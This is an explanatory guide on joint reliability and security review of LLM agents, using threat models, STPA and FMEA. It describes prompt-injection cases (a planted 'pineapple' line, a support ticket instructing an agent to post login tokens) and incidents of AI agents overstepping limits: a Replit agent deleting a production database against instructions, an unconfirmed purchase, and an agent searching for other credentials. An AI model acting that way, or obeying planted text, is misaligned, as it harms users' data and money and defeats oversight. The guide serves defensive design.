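# Reviewing LLM agent designs for reliability and security together

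## Reliability and security in an agent system

An LLM agent is a large language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and receive the results. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can edit files, query a database, send an email or pay a bill.

An agent can fail by accident, such as when a connection drops or the model misreads a date, or because somebody attacks it. Separate engineering teams often handle these two problems. *Reliability* is how dependably a system performs its intended function under stated conditions, assuming no adversary. *Security* is how well the system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability (roughly, secrets stay secret, data stays intact and the service stays up) against an adversary who chooses the inputs and the timing.

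A single design feature of an agent often affects both its reliability and its security, which is a reason to review the two together. If an agent has permission to delete any file on a server, it can delete a year of its owner's work through a misunderstanding, and an attacker who manages to steer it can delete the same files on purpose. A change that helps the agent finish more of its tasks can also make it easier to attack.

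### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to pay this morning's invoice from the print shop. The *harness*, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, notes from *memory* (text that the harness saved in earlier sessions, perhaps that the print shop is a regular supplier) and the user's request. The harness passes this text to the model. The model produces a *tool call*, a request that the harness carry out an action, in this case a mailbox search for "invoice". The harness checks that the agent has permission to search mail, runs the search and appends the result to the text, which completes one turn.

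On the next turn the model receives the longer text and requests the message itself. A turn or two later it requests a payment of €240 to the account number on the invoice. The loop ends when the model produces a plain answer instead of a tool call.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on systems such as a mailbox or a bank. Much of a design review therefore concerns ordinary software. A payment, unlike a search, has a *side effect*, which is a change outside the agent. Deleting a line from the text does not reverse the payment.

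Neither the developer nor the user wrote the invoice, yet it now sits in the same text as their instructions. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where the model treats text in the data an agent reads as instructions. In a harmless case, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's owner has added a sentence asking any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". The agent returns a summary that is accurate enough but ends with "pineapple".

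The page's owner did this without an account on the user's machine and without breaking into anything. Developers can mark which parts of the text come from whom and can train models to give those parts different weight. But the model still processes all of the text as one sequence, and nothing in that process guarantees that it will treat a stranger's sentence only as data. If the invoice had a new account number in place of the pineapple, the same weakness could move money.

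### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) supplies much of the vocabulary for discussing accidents and attacks together. It defines a *failure* as an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. Not every fault leads to a failure, because some faults lie dormant and many errors never reach the users.

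Suppose the bank carries out the €240 payment but its confirmation gets lost. The lost message is the fault. The agent's text records a timeout, and the model takes the invoice to be unpaid, which is the error. If the next tool call looks up recent transactions, the error is corrected before it affects the user. If the agent pays again instead, the print shop receives €480 in total, and the double payment is the failure.

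The same chain covers attacks. Avizienis and colleagues define a *vulnerability* as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and they hold that an external fault can do no harm without one. In the soup example, the sentence on the page is the external fault, and the model's tendency to follow it is the vulnerability. A reviewer can't remove all such sentences from the web, but can work on reducing the model's tendency to follow them and limiting the damage when it does.

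Their definition of failure also covers a service that complies with its specification but fails because the specification described the intended function badly. This matters a good deal for agents, because a plain-language request is a specification, usually one with little detail. For example, "Clean up the project folder" doesn't specify which files the user would miss.

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and list it as one of five attributes of *dependability*. The others are availability (readiness for correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment), integrity (no improper alterations of the system) and maintainability. They define security as the combination of confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity and availability. The two fields came to share integrity and availability as dependability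 researchers realised that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem and security researchers realised that they had concentrated too much on confidentiality.

Reliability and security overlap on availability, because a crashed server and a deliberate flood of requests both leave the user without an agent. They also overlap on integrity. In a security context, Avizienis and colleagues read "improper" alteration as "unauthorised" alteration, and an alteration can be unauthorised even when there is no attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's required confirmation. The purchase is an example of an *overeager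 action*, a step toward finishing the user's task that goes beyond what the user authorised.

Both incidents had reliability causes, but both breached integrity, which is a security property. If an organisation sorts problems into accidents and attacks before looking at the damage, its reliability and security teams can each reasonably leave cases like these to the other.

### Chance and choice

The condition "assuming no adversary" comes from ordinary engineering usage, not from the 2004 taxonomy, which counts malicious faults among the things that can interrupt correct service. *Securing Systems through Software Reliability Engineering*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, defines software reliability as the ability to perform a required function "under stated conditions", and the conditions people state normally assume no attack. Rabanser and colleagues likewise measure agent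 reliability under natural variation and incidental faults, and leave attacks out. A good score on such reliability metrics therefore doesn't show what happens when someone is trying to cause a failure.

Suppose each attempt to make an agent misbehave succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. This chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, reaches about 63% by the 100th ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), and is about 95% by the 300th.

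The same calculation applies to accidents. An agent that handles 100 invoices a day and has a 1% chance of mishandling each will mishandle at least one on 63% of days. Accidents and attacks differ in which invoice goes wrong and what follows. An accident affects a random invoice, usually a small one, and someone in accounts will probably correct it. An attacker targets the largest transfer every time and keeps trying until an attempt works, and each attempt may take no more than an email. The attacker also chooses the number of attempts, $n$, unless the design limits it.

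The 63% figure depends on the doubtful assumption that attempts are independent. It is too high if the model always gives the same output for the same text, because a failed attack will fail again when repeated. It is too low if the attacker learns from each refusal and rewrites the text, because later attempts then have more than a 1% chance of succeeding.

The rate of accidental failures depends on how often each input occurs in normal use, but an attacker can choose an input that causes a failure. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 equally common invoice layouts and always reads the wrong account number on one of them. Ordinary users will see a failure rate of 0.01%, and a test on a thousand typical invoices has only about a 10% chance of including the bad layout. An attacker who finds that layout will succeed every time. *Co-design for Security and Reliability* (2025), a Columbia University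 dissertation, makes the same point about hardware, where engineers guarding against cosmic rays can assume that the rays are not deliberately aimed to bypass the protection.

The difference between reliability and security also affects how standard risk diagrams combine probabilities. A fault tree starts from a system failure and works down to the basic events that could cause it, and an attack tree does the same with an attacker's steps. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) report in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that when any one of several causes is enough, a fault tree adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, while an attack tree takes the largest. If an agent has two independent routes to a wrong payment, with probabilities of 10% and 2%, the fault tree gives 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.002, or 11.8%, and the attack tree gives 10%.

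The attack figure is lower because it describes a single attempt by the best route. With twenty independent attempts, it rises to about 88%. Closing the 2% route lowers the accident figure from 11.8% to 10% but leaves the attack figure unchanged. Any repair helps against accidents, but only a repair to the easiest route helps against an attacker who can choose which one to use.

This is also why redundancy, which works well against random faults, works less well against attacks. *Reliability and Security* (2004), a post on the blog Shostack + Friends, credits this point to the security researcher Crispin Cowan. The contrast can be overstated, though. Neumann (1995), in *Reliability and Security*, calls both reliability and security weak-link phenomena and observes that several links can fail together by accident as well as by intent.

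### The password manager and the power drill

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with an accident at Google on September 27, 2012. Years earlier, engineers had built an internal password manager for a small group of system administrators. Among other things, it held the password for the guest WiFi on the company's commuter buses. That day the transportation team emailed thousands of employees to say that the WiFi password had changed, and many of them went to the password manager to look it up.

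The load made the primary copy of the service unresponsive. The load balancer, which distributes requests among copies, sent the traffic to the secondary copy, which failed in the same way within moments. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that when one copy fails from overload, its traffic moves to the remaining copies and makes them more likely to fail too. The secondary copy would have been sound protection against a broken disk, but it could not protect the service from too many requests.

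Up to this point, the incident was only a reliability problem. The service had not failed in five years, so the on-call engineer had never dealt with an outage of it. Restarting it required a smart card for a hardware security module, a device that guards cryptographic keys. The cards were in safes, and engineers in Australia could not open theirs because the combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California happened to have memorised the combination of the safe there and fetched a card, but the service rejected it with an obscure error message. The engineers in Australia then spent an hour drilling open their safe, but their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the team worked out that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the service came back.

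No attacker was involved in the outage. The card requirement and the safes were sensible precautions for a system full of secrets, but for a few hours they kept the service's owners from starting it. The worse defect was a circular dependency in which opening the safe required the password manager, which couldn't be started without opening the safe. Nobody had discovered this in five years without an outage. A team building an agent can create the same loop without noticing, for example by keeping the credentials for its emergency stop in a vault that only the agent's own deployment tool can unlock.

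### Four relations between measures

Industrial plant engineers have names for the ways such measures interact. Li and Hankin's *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (2015) traces a set of four names to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010). Kolb and colleagues take their definitions of the same four from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues, 2015). The following sections apply these names to agent designs.

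*Independence* means that the measures do not affect each other. For example, a calculator tool does arithmetic for the model and encryption protects the traffic between the harness and the mail server, but neither changes how well the other works.

*Conditional dependence* means that one property relies on a requirement for the other being met. Suppose a check in the harness blocks payments above a limit, and looks the limit up in a settings database. If the database is down, the security check cannot work until someone fixes that reliability problem. Stopping payments in the meantime is called failing closed, and letting them through is called failing open. Reliability can also depend on security, since backups cannot restore a damaged project if an attacker has overwritten them. The Columbia dissertation describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which reliability methods assume there are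 no attacks, which only security can ensure, while security mechanisms have to be reliable themselves.

*Mutual reinforcement* means that a measure for one property also strengthens the other. If an agent that summarises email has read-only access to the mailbox, it cannot delete a message, either through a misunderstanding or because an email contained an instruction to do so. Adkins and colleagues make the same argument for requiring several people to authorise a sensitive operation, which guards against a malicious insider and catches honest mistakes.

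*Antagonism* means that the measures conflict. The textbook example is a door lock, which Kolb and colleagues model in several notations. Locking the door keeps out burglars but is dangerous in a fire. An agent system has a similar conflict if its harness reruns the model whenever a check rejects a tool call. The retries correct many accidental errors, but each one also gives a planted instruction another chance to succeed. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time on one try succeeds about 3% of the time over three independent tries.

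Nearly all of this literature is about safety, so applying its labels to reliability needs some care. Kolb and colleagues define safety broadly, as the absence of unintended failures, and under that definition the labels also apply to reliability with little trouble. They fit less well under the narrower definition in Avizienis and colleagues. An agent that halts at every doubtful step may be perfectly safe by that definition, but it is not reliable, because it does not get the work done. A reviewer should therefore expect more antagonism between security and reliability than the plant engineers found between security and safety.

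Li and Hankin offer a way to decide which label applies. They list the conditions that make a system safe or unsafe, secure or insecure, then score safety and security separately by counting the good conditions that hold and subtracting the bad ones that hold. Then they change the design and score it again. If one score rises while the other falls, the change is antagonistic. In their hypothetical example, a pipeline has a backup shutdown in case an attacker jams the main one, and a security patch accidentally blocks the backup.

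Scoring both properties before and after every change is worth copying. The scores are crude, because every condition counts equally, whether it concerns a misspelt log entry or a leaked password. The test for reinforcement is also lenient. It requires only that one score rise and the other not fall, so a measure that leaves the second property unchanged would pass, although that would ordinarily be called independence. More elaborate methods have not fixed these weaknesses. Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen formal modelling methods and found that none had introduced a new metric for the dependencies between safety and security. For now, the labels help a reviewer notice and describe a conflict, but the reviewer still has to judge how much security a given gain in reliability is worth.

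## One threat model for accidents and attacks

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, what could harm it and how. Security teams usually write one with only attackers in mind. A joint review needs one that also covers accidents such as dropped connections and misread names.

### Drawing the system

Suppose the receptionists at a clinic use an agent for correspondence. It can open patient records, read incoming mail, look up doctors through an outside vendor's address book plug-in, and send email. The reviewer first lists the assets, which are the things the clinic would mind losing. Here they are the records, a working mail service, and the passwords and access tokens that the harness holds. The reviewer then draws a box for each part of the system and an arrow for each flow of data.

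A *trust boundary* is a place where data or requests pass between components that different parties control. Incoming mail crosses one because anyone can write to the clinic. The address book's answers cross one because the vendor controls them, and all outgoing mail crosses one too.

The records database is inside the clinic, but it contains scanned letters from patients, so the diagram has to show who can write a piece of text as well as where the clinic stores it. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes an attack that depended on this difference. A company's ticket tracker automatically imported support requests from the public. An attacker submitted a request with instructions for the agent to look for login tokens and post them in a publicly visible comment.

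The article takes its main test from the programmer Simon Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" is access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three, like the clinic's, can leak data to an attacker. The test works only if the diagram shows every route by which data can leave. Loading an image from the web sends a request to a server, and the image's address can carry data, so a browsing tool that appears only to read needs an outgoing arrow. Running the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, doesn't help if the container has both a credentials file and a connection to untrusted websites.

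The reviewer labels each arrow with the credential it uses and what else that credential gives access to. Credentials that the agent can reach but doesn't need for the task also belong on the diagram. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

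Finally, the diagram shows each side effect and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a receptionist can delete a draft but can't recall a sent email.

### Seven sources of a harmful action

Auto mode is a setting of Anthropic's coding agent in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's threat model for it lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happens to find. The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. The other two are prompt injection and a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see such misalignment in practice.

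Overeager actions and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart. Anthropic attributes the deletion of some remote code branches to overeagerness, but also says that the agent had misinterpreted an instruction. Similarly, Microsoft says in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because the boundaries were unclear or the permissions too broad.

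Anthropic's four categories all concern what the model decides to do. A review of the whole system must also cover infrastructure faults, malicious users and compromised tools. *Understanding Adversaries*, by Adkins, Huska and Barnason, describes an infrastructure fault in which a cat damaged a power supply near a Google data centre in Belgium, setting off failures that corrupted data. It also points out that insider risk includes malicious, negligent and accidental acts, so a reviewer can infer little about the owner's intentions from a valid account.

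*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The same two headings work for accidents, with a third for repetition.

| Source | Control over content and timing | Information available | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fault | None | None | Until someone repairs the cause |
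| Honest model mistake | None on purpose; the input determines it | The text given to the model | On similar inputs |
| Overeager action | The model picks an extra step within its permissions | That text, plus any files and credentials within reach | When a task is vague or blocked |
| Misaligned model | The model picks the action and the moment | The same, perhaps with signs of testing or monitoring | Potentially in every copy of the model |
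| Malicious user | The wording, timing and number of requests | The agent's replies and whatever the account can open | As often as the account allows, with changes each time |
| Prompt injection | The planted text and its location, but not the user's task | Often only the agent's public behaviour | Each time an agent reads the text |
| Compromised tool or supply chain | The tool's description, code and results | Every request sent to the tool | On every call, or only after a chosen trigger |

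Some of these entries depend on the agent's design. An outsider who plants text normally knows little about the agent, but Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that its red team, which attacks systems with the owner's permission, could often learn tool names and other internal details by asking. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on these details. Memory changes the last column, because one successful injection can store a false note that the agent reuses in later sessions without further effort from the attacker.

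A compromised component may also stay inactive for months. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a dormant rule in a plug-in or shared memory that is activated by a later email, possibly from a different person. Matsuoka found working demonstrations of the separate steps but, as of August 2026, no public record of anyone carrying out the whole sequence.

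Accidents and attacks can arise from the same weakness. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by whether they start inside the agent, outside it or in its interactions, and assigns each a main underlying mechanism. That mechanism is the same for accidental failures of perception and for adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to make a model misread them. A reviewer who finds either problem should therefore look for the other.

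### What the published lists leave out

STRIDE is a checklist that two Microsoft engineers introduced in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A reviewer goes through the diagram and asks at each part whether any of the six could happen. Most of the terms describe effects, so they can also prompt questions about accidents, such as a record leaking without an attacker. But STRIDE doesn't prompt a reviewer to ask how often the address book returns an outdated entry, and sending the right report twice fits none of the six categories. Prompt injection is also hard to classify because it resembles spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege at once.

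OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). This edition, the current one, lists goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

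Most of OWASP's entries presuppose an attacker, but accidents appear in a few places. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates cascading failures with a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, because of either a hallucination or a planted alert, and other agents then shut down the network. The Replit database deletion appears under rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) associates that entry with misalignment and concealment, but Sotiropoulos's account of the incident begins with a maintenance task the agent had hallucinated, which is closer to an honest mistake. The list has no obvious place for a single wrong lookup that doesn't cascade, or for a lost payment confirmation.

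ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues tactics and techniques used to attack AI systems. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 of November 2025 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026. Cunningham (2026) describes a further expansion in May 2026, which included a filter for each technique's maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. For example, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting.

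A team can also use the catalogue to find where a control would help most. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified chokepoint techniques that the attackers rely on. ATLAS excludes accidents by design, so a team that uses only ATLAS will have no entry for a badly timed server restart.

Microsoft's taxonomy comes closest to covering both accidents and attacks. Its first version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, has a column for security and one for safety. The safety column covers failures that harm users or society, including hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions. The security column includes incorrect permissions and insufficient isolation. A record emailed to the wrong person can belong in both columns, because misreading a name causes this failure only if the agent also has permission to email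 strangers.

Version 2.0, from June 2026, adds seven failure modes: supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, escalation of trust between agents, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, contamination of a session's context, plug-in abuse and disclosure of the agent's capabilities. Only the last can easily happen without an attacker. The update makes the taxonomy more useful for security but does little for accidents, and ordinary infrastructure faults still have no category of their own. Hazard analysis methods from safety engineering, such as STPA and FMEA, suit those faults better.

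### One misdirected report

A receptionist asks the clinic's agent to send Ms Okafor's scan report to her family doctor, Dr Patel, and somebody else receives it. Any of the seven sources could be responsible:

- **Infrastructure fault:** the address book restarts and returns the answer to an earlier query.
- **Honest mistake:** there are two Dr Patels, and the model picks the wrong one.
- **Overeager action:** the agent emails the right doctor and copies in a physiotherapist named in the notes, to save the receptionist a step.
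- **Misaligned model:** a model that pursues completed tasks for their own sake knowingly uses an address that nobody reads, because that closes the request.
- **Malicious user:** the receptionist gives a private address and says it is Dr Patel's.
- **Prompt injection:** an incoming email contains an instruction to AI assistants to send Dr Patel's reports to a new address.
- **Compromised tool:** the mail plug-in sends the report correctly and adds a hidden copy for an attacker.

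Suppose the harness only sends a record to addresses that staff have verified for that patient. This check stops the report in the first four cases and the injection case, without anyone having to work out the cause first. It also stops the malicious receptionist, unless receptionists can edit the verified list. It doesn't stop the compromised plug-in, which adds its hidden copy after the check.

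Anthropic makes a similar argument for its four categories, where the defence is always to block the action. If a planted instruction leads the agent to post secrets to an outside website, the classifier can reject the request without having seen the instruction, because the user never asked for the secrets to be posted. But checking actions against what the user asked for does not protect against a user who intends harm, or a tool that alters an approved request.

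Limiting access helps in all seven cases, as long as the component that fails or turns hostile can't change the limits. If the harness opens only Ms Okafor's record for this task, the agent can't expose any other record, whatever the cause. Similarly, Matsuoka argues that an agent without write authority can't delete protected data on its own.

How well other controls work depends on the cause. Repeating the lookup may correct an outdated answer, but a compromised address book will return the same false answer again. Asking the receptionist which Dr Patel they meant resolves an honest confusion but doesn't stop a dishonest receptionist. Microsoft recommends verifying the signature and origin of plug-ins and pinning their versions, which reduces supply chain risk but doesn't make a misread name less likely.

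The cause matters again after the incident. Matsuoka notes that different compromises can leave the same record of tool calls but require different evidence and repairs. Deleting the injected email won't remove a note it caused the agent to save in memory, and replacing the model won't remove a malicious plug-in. The harness should therefore log where each address came from, even if the check before sending doesn't use that information. Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results from its classifier, which protects it from planted text but also prevents it from telling whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

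### Treating every error as an attack

Since the most useful controls ignore the cause, a reviewer could skip the list of causes and assume that an adversary chooses every error the model makes. There is a good mathematical reason to do so. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the system can carry out and $L(a)$ the loss from action $a$. Whatever the probabilities of the different actions, the expected loss from one action satisfies

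$$\mathbb{E}[L(a)] \le \max_{a \in A} L(a).$$

Suppose a clinic has 12,000 patients and its agent can open every record and send them all in one email. In the worst case, a single action exposes 12,000 records. Limiting the agent to one record per task reduces that to one. The reviewer can establish this without estimating how often models make mistakes or become misaligned, which makes it a strong argument for the limit when nobody has a trustworthy estimate.

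The bound is easy to misuse, though. $A$ has to include what the plug-ins can do, not just what the model can request; otherwise, the analysis leaves out the hidden copy in the mail plug-in. The bound also applies to one action at a time, so an attacker who can trigger a hundred tasks can still obtain a hundred records.

A worst-case analysis also gives the same result for a careful model and a careless one if they have the same permissions. If the agent sends 200 reports a day, a model that misaddresses 1% of them will cause two incidents a day, while one that misaddresses 0.01% will cause one every 50 days.

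Restrictions designed for the worst case also take work to follow, and they can leave users with less protection than milder ones. If the clinic chooses the better model but assumes that an attacker might have chosen any address, it may have a person check every report. At a minute each, that takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, for each accidental error. The checking would probably get worse over time. Anthropic built auto mode because people who approve many actions stop paying close attention, and because users of its coding agent can avoid the prompts by switching off every permission check.

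Auto mode makes the worst-case assumption only for some actions. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without a classifier check, partly because people can review the edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands and web requests unless a narrower rule already allows them.

The clinic can similarly divide reports by whether an outsider could have influenced the address. The accident rate is a reasonable guide when staff verified the address long ago, but it is of little use when the address is new or came from an incoming email. In those cases, the clinic should assume that an attacker chose the address. If there are five such addresses a day, checking only those takes five minutes instead of more than three hours.

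A newly installed agent has no known accident rate, which is a reason to start with stricter assumptions. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarises guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature. The clinic would also have to revisit its division whenever the diagram changes. For example, if the vendor let doctors edit their own entries in the address book, anyone who took over a doctor's account could choose where the next report goes.

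## Hazard analysis: from losses to enforceable rules

A threat model lists what could go wrong and why, but not which tool calls a developer should forbid. To determine that, an analyst can use hazard analysis, starting from the losses people want to avoid, or from the parts that might fail, and working towards rules that software can check.

### A leak with nothing broken

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease from noon to 1 p.m. the next day. The agent finds a clash with a work meeting with Bob and offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. The user agrees, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change. The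 email reveals the medical appointment.

There was no attacker, and all three tools worked. A test that checked only whether the meeting had moved and the attendees had heard about it would pass.

### Working down from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson began developing in 2004, suits this kind of case because it doesn't assume that an accident requires a component to fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats accidents as a problem of inadequate control, which can arise from interactions between components that all meet their own requirements. The handbook's procedure has four steps.

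The analyst first lists the losses, meaning anything of value that the people affected would find unacceptable to lose. For the calendar agent, the user could lose privacy and the attendees could miss a change of plan. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Here, one hazard is that an outgoing email contains event details its recipient has no right to see. The hazard doesn't guarantee a loss, because Bob may never open the email, but the designers can control only what the email contains, not whether he opens it. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that an email must contain only details its recipient is allowed to see.

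Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual components in them. "The model misjudged the title" is a possible cause of a leak, and listing it as the hazard would make other causes easy to overlook.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the *control structure*. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The user instructs the agent, the agent commands the calendar and the mail server, and these return event lists and delivery reports. Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of what it controls, and many accidents begin when that picture is wrong. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a defect. For example, the calendar agent has to decide what Bob may see, but the event list doesn't mark which details are private.

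The diagram can also include the people who configure the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI systems and lists eight hazards. One is that the safeguards don't match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. A company could create that hazard by letting the calendar agent act without asking while keeping rules written for an agent that always asked.

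In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of *unsafe control action*:

| Type | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent moves the meeting but emails nobody, and Bob turns up at noon |
| Giving the command | The agent emails Bob the title of the medical appointment |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent announces the move, and then the calendar rejects it |
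| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | An agent that could share the calendar lets Bob pick a new time, then leaves the sharing on |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, so it doesn't apply to sending a single email. Leveson and Thomas call the set of four types provably complete, but an analyst can still miss an entry within one of them.

The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The model might fail to see that the name of a clinic is sensitive. The user might have asked the agent to "explain the change", meaning only the new time. A sound command can also be carried out unsafely, for instance if the agent writes to the meeting's mailing list and the mail server still has a former colleague on it. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors such as "label missing", because a list hides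 how factors combine. Each scenario leads to a further constraint or a design change.

### Adding an adversary

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended this approach to security by shifting attention from the threat to the system structure it exploits. The extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the same losses, control structure and unsafe actions, but in the scenarios the analyst also considers whether an adversary could deliberately cause each flaw. According to Leveson and Thomas, this means checking whether someone could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the commands and the feedback.

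Anyone can send the calendar user an invitation, so an attacker could send one whose description asks AI assistants to give full reasons whenever they move a meeting. The agent would then send Bob the same email as before. The unsafe action and the constraint are the same in both cases, so a check on outgoing emails that enforces the constraint covers both the accident and the attack.

The drawback of considering the adversary this late is that the analyst looks at attacks only as routes to losses already on the list. If nobody listed the bill for running the model as a loss, no scenario will include an attacker who sends ten thousand clashing invitations to run it up. The threat model from the previous section is a useful check because it starts from what each attacker can reach.

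### From requirements to rules

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They list the people affected, work out what each of them values, turn those values into losses and identify the behaviour that could cause them. For the calendar agent, they arrive at two requirements:

1. Notification emails include only the essential details of the event (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
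2. Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A model can try to follow these sentences, but a program can't check whether a reason is "personal" or a notice "prompt". Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them as two specifications:

1. All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Users may confirm the privacy labels. Every email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
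2. One email to every attendee must directly follow each update of an event.

The first specification is an example of information-flow control, which restricts where data may go. Under it, Bob may see the title of his own meeting but not the title of the medical appointment. The second specification is a rule about the order of events.

Rewriting a requirement as a specification can change its meaning, so a reviewer should try the specifications on real cases. In this example, the agent chose 3 p.m. because of the appointment, so under a strict reading of the rule, the new time is derived from private information. A checker that enforced that reading would block the notice that the second specification requires, unless the user released the time first.

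To enforce the specifications, Doshi and colleagues sort actions into four tiers. A *blocklist* denies unacceptable flows, such as putting private data in an email. A *mustlist* requires certain steps, such as emailing each attendee after an update. An *allowlist* lets safe steps run without asking the user, such as the first notice to each attendee. *Confirmation* requires the agent to ask the user before ambiguous or high-stakes actions, such as including anything private. Software outside the agent would check each tool call against these lists before the call runs.

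The mustlist is harder to enforce than the other three because a check can block a bad email but can't make the mail server deliver a good one. If the server goes down just after the agent moves the meeting, the rule is already broken, and the harness has to retry the email or move the meeting back.

The tiers can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so a block that lasted for the rest of the task would also stop every required notice. They suggest a more flexible policy that hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which protects the appointment and still lets the agent tell Bob about the move.

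All of this relies on labels. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, so that each tool must declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", which would trigger a confirmation. If a tool wrongly labeled the clinic appointment as public, the blocklist would fail even though no rule had been broken.

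### What the Alloy check establishes

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed size, for one that violates a stated property. The analyser quickly found violations without the policies, including private data reaching an external email, and found none with them. It also found sequences in which the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without a leak, so the policies don't prevent leaks merely by making the agent refuse every request.

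The check shows that, in the modelled system and within the size limit, the rules prevent the leak and still allow useful work. It doesn't cover longer sequences that the search didn't reach, wrong labels, or tools that behave differently from their declarations. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls, so the result also doesn't cover programming mistakes that could let a call bypass the rules.

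Even so, this is a different kind of evidence from a test of a model that screens emails. Doshi and colleagues point out that screening only raises the chance of catching an attack, whereas a correctly enforced rule removes the small chance of success that a persistent attacker could exploit.

### Working up from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. In the traditional version, the analyst also scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*.

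Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI and sort failures into four diagnostic levels:

1. **Technical component:** the model, its data or a tool fails, for example through a wrong prediction or a timeout.
2. **Operational loop:** the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory, skips a check or retries without limit.
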